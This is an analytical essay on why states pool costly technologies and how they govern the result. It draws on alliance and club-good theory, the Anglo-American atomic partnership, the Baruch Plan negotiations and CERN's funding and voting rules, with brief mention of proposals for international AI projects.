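# How states govern shared high-stakes technology projects, from the atomic bomb to artificial intelligence

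## Why states share a costly technology, and why they hesitate

A consortium is a group of states, or bodies acting for them, that jointly fund and govern one project under an agreement. Around 1970, France and West Germany agreed to develop the Alpha Jet, a military training jet, and both air forces flew it. In 1985, the same two governments and three others tried to agree on a joint fighter, but France left the talks to build its own.

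States have shared, or tried to share, high-stakes technologies from the atomic bomb in 1943 to uranium enrichment and satellites, and some people now propose the same for advanced artificial intelligence. Each time, the partners have to decide why they are pooling resources, who gets access to the results, and how to keep military use within the stated purpose. The answers depend on one another. A state that joined to save money will care mostly about getting its share of the results, while a state that joined to monitor a neighbour may be satisfied if no partner gets them.

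### What pooling buys

Cost is the plainest motive. Suppose a technology costs 12 units to develop, however many states use it, and is worth 9 to each of three states. A state that builds alone pays 12 for something worth 9 and loses 3, so nobody builds. If the three split the bill, each pays 4 and comes out 5 ahead. Even two of them could manage it, at 6 each and a gain of 3. (Real projects rarely do quite this well, because the total cost tends to rise as partners join.)

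A state may have the money for a technology but lack something else it needs. Tucker (1991) records in *Partners and rivals* that, for the European fighter's engine, the German firm was strongest in the compressor, the British firm in the section that generates thrust and the Italian firm in the gearbox. A country can close such a gap by paying to train its own engineers, but that takes years. If it lacks an ore or a suitable site, it may not be able to close the gap at all.

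The remaining motives concern trust. A state may open its project to rivals to reassure them, since foreign engineers on the site can see what happens there. Or it may want to restrain a partner, because a country supplied by a shared plant has less reason to build its own and would find it harder to justify one. Both strategies work best when the consortium includes the states its members trust least, which is also when sharing looks most dangerous.

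### Collective goods and club goods

Whether three states will split a bill of 12 depends on what happens to one that refuses to pay. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) call something a collective good if nobody can feasibly exclude non-payers, if an extra user costs the existing users little or nothing, or if both are true. Their main example is deterrence. An army that deters an attack on France and Germany also protects Belgium, at almost no extra cost, whatever Belgium spends.

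They conclude from this that the largest ally pays more than its share. If two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, face the same cost for each unit of defence, each keeps buying until one more unit is worth less to it than the unit costs. Big Atlantis has more to protect, so it stops later. By then the total is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis has no reason to add anything. Big Atlantis pays for everything in this simple version. The imbalance shrinks, but doesn't disappear, once the model allows for what each country has already given up to pay for defence. The allies also buy too little defence in total, because each weighs the full cost of an extra unit against only its own part of the benefit.

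NATO's figures for 1964 loosely fit the argument that larger allies spend a larger share of their national product on defence. The United States spent 9.0 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent, and across fourteen members the rank correlation between economic size and share was 0.49. Portugal had one of the smallest economies but ranked second, at 7.7 percent. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser use that war to illustrate that an ally will spend more on forces that also serve some purpose of its own. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, an article published more than twenty years later, presents evidence against the argument about size and finds the meaning of "free riders", as applied to America's allies, still unclear.

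A consortium can learn more from the exception, NATO's shared infrastructure. The members paid for common pipelines and depots by negotiated percentages, so each ally bore a fixed share of every addition. By Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63 percent of the members' combined income and did about 74 percent of their military spending, but paid only 37 percent of the shared infrastructure costs. Fixed percentages do not explain all of that difference, because the facilities stood in continental Europe and became the property of the host countries, which had their own good reasons to contribute.

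Most jointly built technology is less collective than deterrence. The economist James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) deals with goods that fall between purely private and purely public, and Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) quotes his view that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness". Members can share a club good, such as a swimming pool, without using it up, and they can exclude anyone who has not paid. According to Marciano (2021), in *Retrospectives*, Buchanan wanted clubs to let each person pay exactly what he was willing to pay, without an outside observer having to judge what the good was worth to him.

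Clubs also have a best size. In the example, a fourth member would cut each payment from 4 to 3, so the original three should admit it only if its presence lowers the value of the technology to each of them by less than 1. But a consortium can choose its size only while it can still refuse access. A satellite operator can refuse a channel to a state that has not paid. Once a design leaks, however, outsiders have a copy that works as well as the original, and they get for free what the members paid for.

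### Relative gains

The discussion so far has assumed that each state weighs only its own costs and benefits. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) argued that states must also consider relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with what others gain. Like other realists, he started from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. In his view, a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that brings it large gains if it expects its partners to gain more, because a partner's advantage may one day become a threat.

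Grieco put the idea into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines. A state's utility is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the gap bothers it. Take Lieshout's numbers: the state expects 25 and its partner 60. With k at 0.7 the utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state just about joins. With k at 0.8 it is −3, and the state stays out. Lieshout's purpose was to show that the formula is more lenient than Grieco's own wording, under which any gap in the partner's favour would end the matter. He also had what seems to me the better complaint, that Grieco forgot to ask what happens if there is no deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that profits more than it does.

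According to Tucker, Grieco lists five conditions that raise k, a state's sensitivity. It rises when (1) the partner is a long-standing adversary, (2) the matter concerns security rather than trade, (3) the state's own power is declining, (4) gains turn readily into new capabilities in the same field, or (5) those capabilities carry over into other fields. Dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes, meets at least conditions 2, 4 and 5, even between friends.

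Two replies appeared in 1991. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but showed that it weakens quickly as more states compete. If two states out of ten cooperate, and one gains 5 and the other 7, the first loses 2 relative to its partner but gains 5 relative to each of the eight outsiders. Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints that states face rather than a fixed desire to be ahead. States have to watch the gap when a partner could use its advantage to attack without suffering too much itself, but they can let a partner gain more when war would be too destructive to be worth fighting. In a blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political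 scientist concludes from Powell's later work that a state's security environment explains how much it cares about relative gains.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his result did not depend on them. Even if Snidal is right, his result is only limited reassurance for a consortium built around one or two strong states, because he allowed that relative gains may still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states matter most.

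### When the leader joins

The calculation is different if one of the three states in the example leads the field, can build the technology by itself, and values sole possession at 20. Alone, it pays 12 and has a net gain of 8. Joining would cut its cost from 12 to 4, but sharing would also make the technology worth less to it. It should join only if that loss is no more than the 8 it saves.

| The leader's choice | Value to the leader | Payment | Net gain |
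|---|---|---|---|
| Build alone and keep it | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Share, and the value falls to 14 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Share, and the value falls to 11 | 11 | 4 | 7 |

The leader joins at 14 but stays out at 11, although by joining it would still gain 7 and its partners would gain 5 each.

The partners can try to bring the leader back in by compensating it. Under what Tucker calls the compensation principle, the weaker side has to improve the terms or make a side payment to cover the stronger side's loss of position. If the two partners pay 5 each, the leader pays only 2 and gains 9, which is better for it than building alone, and the partners still gain 4 each.

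The other two states can also threaten to build the technology together, which would gain them 3 each. The leader's gain of 8 from building alone depends on nobody else having the technology. If the pair's project reduced the value to the leader to 11, building alone at a cost of 12 would lose it 1, and sharing for a gain of 7 would be much better. This is Lieshout's point about the alternative to a deal, applied to the partners' advantage. The threat works only if the leader believes the pair would finish soon. A rival project that arrives ten years late, or produces something inferior, leaves most of the original value of 20 intact.

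How far behind the partner is matters as well. In Tucker's model the stronger side's net payoff from working together is

y = bx − ae^x

where x is the weaker side's capability as a fraction of the stronger side's, b scales the benefits and a scales the sensitivity to lost position. The payoff peaks where x equals the natural logarithm of b/a. With b/a at 1.65, for example, the ideal partner is about half as capable as the leader. A much weaker partner has little to bring, and a near-equal one is too likely to overtake. Tucker compared two Franco-German aircraft projects, one with a moderate gap between the firms and one with a small gap, which is the contrast between the Alpha Jet and the fighter. Two cases can illustrate such a model but hardly test it.

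### Promises after the money is spent

These sums hold only if every member gets what it paid for. Suppose the three original states have each paid their 4, and the finished plant is on one member's territory. The host now demands another 4 each from the other two before it lets them in. They would pay, because the technology is worth 9 to each of them and the first 4 is gone either way, so paying any second bill below 9 is better than walking away. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Once a party has sunk money into something that has little use outside the deal, the other party can reopen the terms. A state that foresees a second bill of more than 5 will not sign, so a project that would have left all three better off never starts.

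This can happen without the host planning it, through a change of government or a new export law. Better information does not solve the problem either. Powell (2004) describes how bargains can fail even when both sides know everything relevant, because neither can bind itself to keep an agreement that it will later gain by breaking. In an alliance, it is the large power whose bargaining position is weakened. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that once it signs the treaty, it loses its best source of leverage, the threat to leave a small ally undefended. In a consortium that can shut members out, whoever controls access has that kind of leverage.

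Partners can protect themselves in several ways, none of them complete. They can pay in stages, divide the critical parts so that each member holds something the others need, or rely on the prospect of future dealings to discourage cheating. The blog post on relative gains gives the standard illustration of this last protection, a game in which each player loses 1 a round if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, so that over three rounds each loses either 3 or 15. It also raises the objection that if one player can eliminate the other, there may be no next round. A technology that promises a decisive military lead therefore weakens this protection when the members need it most. The surest safeguard is for each member to take home a working copy, or the knowledge to make one.

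That safeguard makes the last of the three questions harder. Many agreements contain a peaceful-purposes clause, a treaty article that limits a project or its results to non-military or non-aggressive use. The two limits are quite different, since a reconnaissance satellite is military but need not be aggressive. Inspectors have trouble checking compliance with either, because a dual-use result looks much the same whatever its owner intends. Engineers trained on the civilian project can also use their skills on a military one without moving any equipment.

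The natural penalty for breaking the clause is to cut the offender off, which hurts a member that still depends on the shared plant but barely affects one that has its own copy. Partners who want the clause to hold therefore have a reason to keep the results in one place under common control, while partners who fear hold-up have a reason to spread them out. This choice also affects the leader's decision to join. If the leader expects its partners to turn the results into weapons whatever the treaty says, it will value the shared technology at closer to 11 than to 14.

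## The atomic bomb, 1943 to 1958: a wartime partnership and a failed plan for common ownership

Britain ran the risk of hold-up in 1943, when it merged its work on an atomic bomb into an American project whose large plants were all in North America. In the preamble to the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), signed on 19 August, Roosevelt and Churchill said that pooling "all available British and American brains and resources" would get the work done sooner, and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic during the war would be wasteful. The United States would therefore pay most of the cost, and it got the better postwar terms.

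### The terms of 1943 and 1944

The two leaders promised never to use the bomb against each other, to use it against anyone else only with each other's consent, and to give third parties no information about it unless both agreed. The consent rule gave Britain a veto over a weapon that the United States was mostly paying for. British representatives consented to the bombing of Japan in July 1945. The information rule, however, prevented Britain from taking what it knew to another country if the Americans disappointed it.

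Britain also gave up any guaranteed share of the commercial benefits. The American president would set the terms on which it shared in any industrial advantage after the war, and Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

A Combined Policy Committee in Washington ran the partnership, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. It agreed the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant. The agreement set no voting rule, and the committee worked under the governments' control, so it could not overrule either the American or the British government. Canada had a seat but did not sign the agreement. In a letter of 11 August, now at the University of Cambridge (1943), Churchill proposed a Canadian member because of Canada's part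 in the project. He sent the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, a copy of the agreement on the day he signed it, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

The rules on information had three levels. Committee members and their immediate advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange everything with people in the other country who worked on the same section of the field, so Britain had little claim to knowledge of sections where it had nobody working. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the partners would make special arrangements case by case, with the committee's approval, where this helped to finish the bomb quickly. Britain would need this knowledge of large plants to build its own bomb, but its claim to that knowledge depended on temporary wartime needs.

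In June 1944 the partners also set up the Combined Development Trust, under the committee, to buy uranium ore for both countries. This gave Britain something more secure than a right to information, because its access to ore in a British store did not depend on American goodwill.

Churchill tried to extend the partnership into peacetime when he met Roosevelt at the president's home in Hyde Park in September 1944. They initialled an aide-mémoire (a short written record of a conversation) under which "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat until both agreed to end it. They also rejected a suggestion that they tell the world about the project to seek an international agreement on its control.

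The promise was generous, but it depended on very few people. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials found that they had no authenticated copy, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. Churchill's reply, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, enclosed a photograph of the document, which a special section of the Air Ministry had taken and a trusted officer had flown out.

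### How Britain lost access

In November 1945 Truman, King and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. They left the details to the Combined Policy Committee. According to its minutes, which the State Department later published, the American secretary of war explained that there had been no time during Attlee's visit to prepare a formal replacement for the wartime agreement.

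The American official Arneson recounts what happened next in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. The American members of the committee doubted whether they should help put them in a country so exposed to attack. They also pointed out that the United Nations Charter might require them to register a new agreement, which would make the secret partnership public just as the UN began to discuss international control.

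In 1946 Attlee complained to Truman that Britain was entitled to information that would help it catch up, because it had voluntarily given up its own atomic projects at home during the war. He added that the Americans seemed happy to cooperate over raw materials, which benefited them, but much less willing when Britain would benefit. Truman replied that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science. He said nobody had told him it included designs for a plutonium plant, and that he would not have signed if they had.

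This is the hold-up problem from the previous section, except that the United States refused outright instead of demanding better terms. Truman settled on the narrow reading about three months before Congress passed the law that usually gets the blame, the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, of July 1946. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the act created a category of "restricted data", covering mainly weapons and the materials for them, and set punishments for passing such data on to help a foreign country. It also banned any exchange with foreign countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

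A treaty or agreement that the Senate or Congress had approved would override the act. But Roosevelt had made the wartime agreement in secret and on his own authority, without a vote in Congress. The British government published the text only in 1954, as a command paper cited in the record for the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943). Secrecy had made the partnership easier to form, but it left Britain without a commitment from Congress.

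Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new uranium ore equally, although the British programme was far smaller. Ore piled up in Britain while the Americans ran short, and in November 1947 Washington decided to reopen talks. According to Arneson, it wanted the British stockpile, a satisfactory share of the Belgian Congo's output and British help in obtaining uranium from South Africa.

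The United States, Britain and Canada recorded the result on 7 January 1948 as a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement rather than a treaty. It superseded the *Quebec Agreement*, so the United States no longer needed Britain's consent to use the bomb. From then on the United States received most of the available ore, and British stocks fell to what current operations needed. In return, the American president gave up control over Britain's industrial use of atomic energy, and the three countries agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed.

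The exchange was poor for Britain, though perhaps not as poor as it looks, because Britain could not have used the surplus ore for some time and could not have enforced a veto on a president who had decided to go to war. The weak point was the phrase about national laws, which allowed the McMahon Act to restrict the access Britain received in return for its ore. Arneson acknowledges that the United States shared less than the British wanted.

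### What a British bomb changed

Britain built its own bomb and tested it off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952. The test removed one reason for American secrecy, which could no longer prevent a British bomb, but it did not reopen the partnership by itself. In a memorandum probably written for the Bermuda conference of December 1953, Arneson still described the 1946 act as the obstacle.

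Congress loosened the act slightly in 1954. In the autumn of 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in the megaton range. Congress made a larger change in 1958, allowing the government to share weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own atomic weapons. Britain was the only ally that qualified.

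The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. It restored the exchange of classified information and went well beyond the wartime rules by covering weapon design and letting Britain buy a reactor for a nuclear submarine. An amendment in 1959 added transfers of nuclear material and of the non-nuclear parts of weapons. The agreement did not restore the British veto, and it gives neither country a say over when the other uses its bombs. It remains in force. The part on transfers of material and components had to be renewed, usually every ten years, until the two governments removed the expiry date in 2024.

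It is hard to say how much of this Britain owed to its own bomb. The condition that Congress wrote into the law suggests that the bomb mattered a great deal. But nearly six years passed between the first British test and the agreement, and Sputnik and Britain's hydrogen bomb came within weeks of each other, so either could have been decisive.

### A plan to own the dangerous part in common

While Britain was losing its access, officials in Washington were drafting an offer to share atomic energy with every country, including the Soviet Union. The United States, Britain and Canada had called for United Nations control in November 1945, and the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission two months later. To prepare the American position, Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee, and David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, led a board of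 five consultants. The board included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan of March 1946 became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion to bombs as long as rival nations owned and ran their own atomic plants. A reactor that generates power also produces plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and inspectors can observe a reactor much more easily than they can tell what its owner intends to do with it.

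The consultants proposed instead that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Inspectors would then not have to prove what a uranium mine was for, because any mine that belonged to someone else would be a violation. The consultants called the mere existence of such a mine a "red light". They admitted that a state might hide a single site, but thought it could not hide the whole chain from mine to bomb on a scale large enough to matter.

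The authority would also do research, including on atomic explosives. The consultants expected a body that only policed others to attract weaker staff, fall behind and stop recognising new dangers. Engineers who built reactors and advised national laboratories would learn more on a visit than any official inspector, and their hosts would have a reason to welcome them.

To avoid putting the whole field under one monopoly, the consultants separated dangerous activities from safe ones. They called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small changes, any of the main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, or using these to make a weapon. The authority would therefore control mining, enrichment, plutonium production and weapons research. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small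 research reactors and, under light supervision, operate certain power stations.

The power stations were the doubtful case. They would run on "denatured" fuel, which was plutonium or uranium-235 mixed with a substance that made it unsuitable for bombs and was hard to remove. The consultants estimated that a state that diverted one station's fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons. They also calculated that for every kilowatt the safe stations generated, the dangerous plants that made their fuel would have to generate about one more, so the authority would produce roughly half of all atomic power.

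Much of the plan depended on forecasts. The consultants warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move and that new methods might make denatured fuel usable in weapons. Wu notes that denaturing had still not been demonstrated in practice twenty-five years later, and that prospectors found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946. If states had adopted the plan, the authority would have had more mines to watch and fewer activities it could safely leave to others.

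### Where to put the plants

Barnard and colleagues accepted that an authority with no army could not defend a plant against the country around it, and they thought a UN guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among several countries in a "strategic balance" set out in the founding charter. If one country seized the plant on its territory, the others could take over the similar plants on theirs.

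Suppose the authority runs equal plants in four countries. If one government seizes the plant on its territory, it warns the other three, which can seize their own, so the arms race starts from an even position. If all the plants were in one country, seizing them would give that country a monopoly. The consultants acknowledged that this was the situation in 1946, when the main sites were all in the United States and other countries could rely only on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

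The plan put plants in many countries under a single owner, trying to combine common control with the protection against hold-up that a country gets from having a plant on its own soil. It also addressed relative gains, since no host would gain much over another. But the arrangement works as insurance only if every host could use its plant to make bombs, so if the plan collapsed, more countries would be close to a bomb than before. A country without a plant would have no such insurance.

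The United States would give up the most, but the consultants reassured American readers that it would still hold the advantage if the scheme broke down partway. The authority would take control of raw materials first, while the American plants and bombs would stay where they were until later stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the first talks might save a well-equipped country up to one of the five years it would need to build a bomb.

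According to Wu, three members of Acheson's committee pressed the consultants to write a section on stages. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser to the president, argued that the United States had sent so many soldiers home that it now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. The consultants had not wanted to write the section because they feared that a schedule would imply distrust and make the plan seem American, but they agreed because they expected somebody else to write a worse one.

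### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch presented it to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. The Baruch Plan, which some proposals for international AI projects now invoke, kept the international authority and the stages from the earlier plan but changed several other provisions.

Baruch's best-known change was to call for penalties against any state that made a bomb or interfered with the authority, which the Security Council would impose without a veto. The Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed this. They conceded that their own plan could only provide a warning, but they thought that absolute security was unattainable and that penalties would not work in the politics of the time. Punishing a great power would mean war, and a Council vote could not make that war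 easier to fight. The United States had insisted on the veto a year earlier because it would not let the UN send American forces into action without American consent.

Baruch also weakened the plan for international ownership of mines. A mining engineer on his delegation doubted that one body could manage all the world's deposits, and mining executives lobbied against international ownership. One of Baruch's deputies added that countries which produced uranium as a by-product of other mining would never accept it. Baruch therefore proposed "dominion" over raw materials. A later American memorandum explained that the authority would own the uranium once it was mined, while countries ran the mines under the authority's control. This made the plan easier for mining countries to accept but gave up part of its main advantage, because inspectors would now have to work out whether a lawful national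 mine was hiding some of its output.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months. Meanwhile, committees would work out how to exchange scientific information and make sure everyone complied. The historian Joseph Nogee, quoted by Wu, thought these proposals "really constituted no plan at all", because they left the form of control deliberately vague.

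| Issue | American proposal | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | Dispose of them once controls work, with no date | Destroy them within three months of a ban |
| Dangerous plants | The international authority owns and runs them | No international ownership |
| Inspection | Free access for the authority's staff | Periodic visits to declared sites |
| Punishment | The Security Council acts without a veto | National laws punish offenders, and the veto stays |

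The commission's twelve members were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. At the end of December 1946, ten of them approved a report that largely followed the American proposal, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote did not settle the matter, because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947.

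The commission approved a second, more detailed report that September, with the Soviet Union now voting against it. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted that it was deadlocked. The Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution to approve all three reports. The General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

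### Why the plan failed

The simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union did not want international control on any terms that would have worked. Gromyko told a committee in July 1946 that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because the authority would interfere in a country's internal affairs. His government offered to accept periodic but not permanent inspection, and in the majority's view it practically ignored the problem of secret plants. Wu considers it very likely that progress on the Soviet Union's own bomb hardened its position, and thinks Moscow probably saw an advantage in delay. That is an inference from how the negotiators behaved, since neither the American nor the UN papers show what Stalin would have accepted.

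Critics of the American side point to the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign geologists near the start, because nothing else could begin until the authority controlled raw materials. The United States would have begun by sharing theory, and it could keep making bombs until a later stage for which it set no date. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. A Soviet official could reasonably suspect that the later stages would never come.

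The timetable cannot have been the only obstacle, though, because Gromyko objected to common ownership and permanent inspection as such, and an earlier date for destroying bombs would have answered neither objection. The sequence he proposed was no fairer. The Americans would have disarmed within three months and then waited for a second agreement on controls, which, by Wu's account, the Soviet Union recognised nobody could guarantee.

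A third view is that neither side could check what the other promised, but the obstacle was more political than technical. The commission's scientific committee found no technical reason to think effective control was impossible, although the Soviet member considered its information incomplete. To look for hidden plants, however, inspectors needed to travel freely in the Soviet Union, a closed country whose government saw such access as a danger in itself. Its suspicion had some basis. John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, once suggested that the plan might be a way to change Soviet society, though Acheson discouraged the idea.

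The American promise raised a different problem. Inspectors can count the bombs a country has destroyed, but they cannot check whether it will destroy the rest in five years. Powell describes this difficulty of making promises binding. Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. When the negotiators discussed the disposal of bombs in 1947, they could not agree even on what "destruction" meant. The Americans cared most about the nuclear fuel, which would remain dangerous after the bombs were taken apart, and the Soviet side refused to discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons.

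The commitment problem explains more of the record than either of the other explanations, because it accounts for the order of steps that each side demanded. It does not rule out the first explanation. If Stalin had already decided to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered, he would have found another excuse to reject better terms. The United States never offered a firm date for ending its bomb production, though doing so would have helped to show whether timing was a real obstacle.

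## CERN and Euratom, from the 1950s: keeping joint science apart from weapons

The UN Atomic Energy Commission never agreed on how to control the bomb, but physicists at its meetings got to know diplomats and learned to work with them. Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, recalls that some of these physicists soon thought of using the same methods to create a laboratory for basic physics that several governments would pay for together. Twelve states founded the laboratory as the European Organization for Nuclear Research, or CERN, under a convention of July 1953.

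Four years later, six states created Euratom, a community for civil nuclear energy. CERN could avoid weapons work because its field, particle physics, had little immediate military use. But Euratom dealt in uranium and plutonium, so its treaty needed rules for a member that wanted some for bombs.

### How CERN decides and pays

Physicists at CERN accelerate particles such as protons to very high energies and study what happens when they collide. The accelerators are the main expense. Physicists using an accelerator in California began making discoveries in 1947, and by about 1950, Kowarski writes, no European country seemed willing to pay to keep up alone. The planners first estimated that the new laboratory would cost 120 million Swiss francs over seven years, and soon raised the estimate to 130 million.

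The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and work closely related to it. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. These duties do not bind its members, which may withhold any information they think would harm their security if disclosed, and may use CERN's published results in their own weapons programmes. The ban on military work is therefore easy to obey, but it restricts less than its wording suggests.

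Each CERN member pays in proportion to its average national income over three years. The original convention capped any member's share of the basic programme at 25 percent (UK Foreign Office, 1960). Under the first scale of contributions, Britain and France paid 23.84 percent each, West Germany 17.70 percent and Italy 10.20 percent, which left about 24 percent for the other eight members.

Every state has one vote in the Council, CERN's governing body. In 1953 a simple majority could adopt the budget, so the seven smallest contributors, who together paid 19.44 percent, could in principle have outvoted the five largest. Under a 1971 amendment, the budget needs the approval of two-thirds of the states voting. A later CERN draft resolution proposed that financial decisions should also have enough support "in terms of budgetary contributions".

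The Council still votes by state, but the Finance Committee, which advises it, now uses a form of weighted voting based on what each member pays. Under the committee's terms of reference (CERN, 2022), a recommendation on the budget needs the ordinary majority of states and the support of members that provide 70 percent of the contributions of those present. If everyone attends, members that together pay more than 30 percent can block it. CERN's *Scale of the annual contributions of the Member States for 2026* lists Germany at 20.4 percent and Britain at 15.1 percent of a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs, so those two could block a recommendation together.

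Other rules discourage members from waiting for others to pay. A state that joins late makes a special contribution towards the machines already built, which reduces what the other members pay. Under the 1953 text, no member could give notice to leave for seven years, and a member that fell too far behind with its payments lost its vote. The staff are also barred from taking instructions from any government.

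At first, all of this applied to a single site. The planners compared Copenhagen, Arnhem, Geneva and a town near Paris. Some experts wanted to build around an existing national centre, particularly the one in Copenhagen, but Kowarski's group assumed that a truly multinational laboratory needed its own new site. In October 1952 the provisional council chose Geneva, the only one of the four in a neutral country.

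A single site gives the host the kind of leverage that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted to avoid. The danger is smaller at CERN because if Switzerland seized an accelerator, it would get neither a weapon nor anything it could easily sell, and the foreign physicists who know how to use it would go home.

### Why publication was enough

When CERN publishes a measurement, its members and everyone else receive it at the same time, so W − V, the gap between a partner's gain and a state's own in Grieco's formula for relative gains, is close to zero. A member with better laboratories or stronger industry may still make more of a discovery than its partners, but a finding about mesons is unlikely to lead to a weapon or a product soon enough to worry them. Publishing the design of an enrichment plant would make the problem worse, because it would help outsiders as well as partners build weapons.

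Free publication also creates an incentive not to pay. By Olson and Zeckhauser's reasoning, a small state should let Britain and France pay for the research and then read the published results. CERN partly offsets this incentive by offering benefits that it can withhold from states that do not pay. Under the 1953 text, a member had no right to take part in any activity that it had not helped to pay for. Members also decide what CERN builds. These advantages are limited, since American physicists use the laboratory intensively although the United States has never joined.

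The members' firms also compete for CERN's contracts, where one country's gain is another's loss. Governments are content to share the physics with the whole world, but they still count the orders their own firms receive. CERN therefore tracks how much work goes to each country's industry. This is a mild form of what other European projects call fair return, the rule that a member's industry should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the member pays. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses*, which covers supply contracts from March 2026, lists France, Italy and Switzerland as "well balanced" and Germany and Britain, the two largest contributors, as "poorly balanced".

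### American aims and European ones

In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed at a UNESCO meeting in Florence that European countries set up regional research centres. The US State Department had authorised this. *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige, 2004) argues that the proposal served American strategy as well as European science.

One American aim was to keep up the supply of basic discoveries. Officials believed that the United States had built radar and the atomic bomb on research done elsewhere. Truman had backed developing a hydrogen bomb a few months before the Florence meeting, and some physicists were pressing their colleagues to return to weapons work. If Europeans did more open research in high-energy physics, the United States could benefit from it while its own physicists were working on weapons.

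Washington also wanted West German science and industry to recover as a barrier to communism, but under arrangements that would restrain German militarism. France had just proposed putting coal and steel under joint control for similar reasons. In Krige's view, a joint laboratory served the same purpose in physics, because it let German physicists become leaders in their field again while restricting them to non-military research. Rabi named West Germany as a possible member, although it did not yet belong to UNESCO.

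This helps to explain why Rabi opposed giving the laboratory a reactor. His model was Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York State that nine universities ran together and that was building both an accelerator and a reactor. But he thought a reactor, with its links to atomic power, would divide the European partners, since each would put its national programme and its private dealings with Washington first. Allied law also banned reactor construction in Germany. Krige, defending the article in *CERN's Early History Revisited* (Krige, 2005), added that the French were promoting a laboratory with a reactor, which would necessarily have excluded the Germans.

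Krige's most contentious suggestion is that CERN could also serve as a base for informal intelligence gathering. A State Department report of May 1950, from a panel that included Rabi, had recommended scientific exchange as a discreet way to find out what foreign colleagues could do. An American visitor to an open laboratory could learn a good deal by talking about physics. The 1950 report shows that officials valued this kind of contact, but not that CERN ever produced useful intelligence.

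Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, thought that Krige's article left out too much of the European side. In *Cern's Early History Revisited*, Schopper (2005) points out that Rabi's statement largely summed up two existing initiatives, one by European physicists and another by politicians and writers who wanted a project that would bring their countries together. The dates support him, since the French physicist Louis de Broglie had proposed a joint European research institution to a conference in Lausanne in December 1949, six months before the Florence meeting. Rabi later said that he "bowed out" once UNESCO had adopted the resolution.

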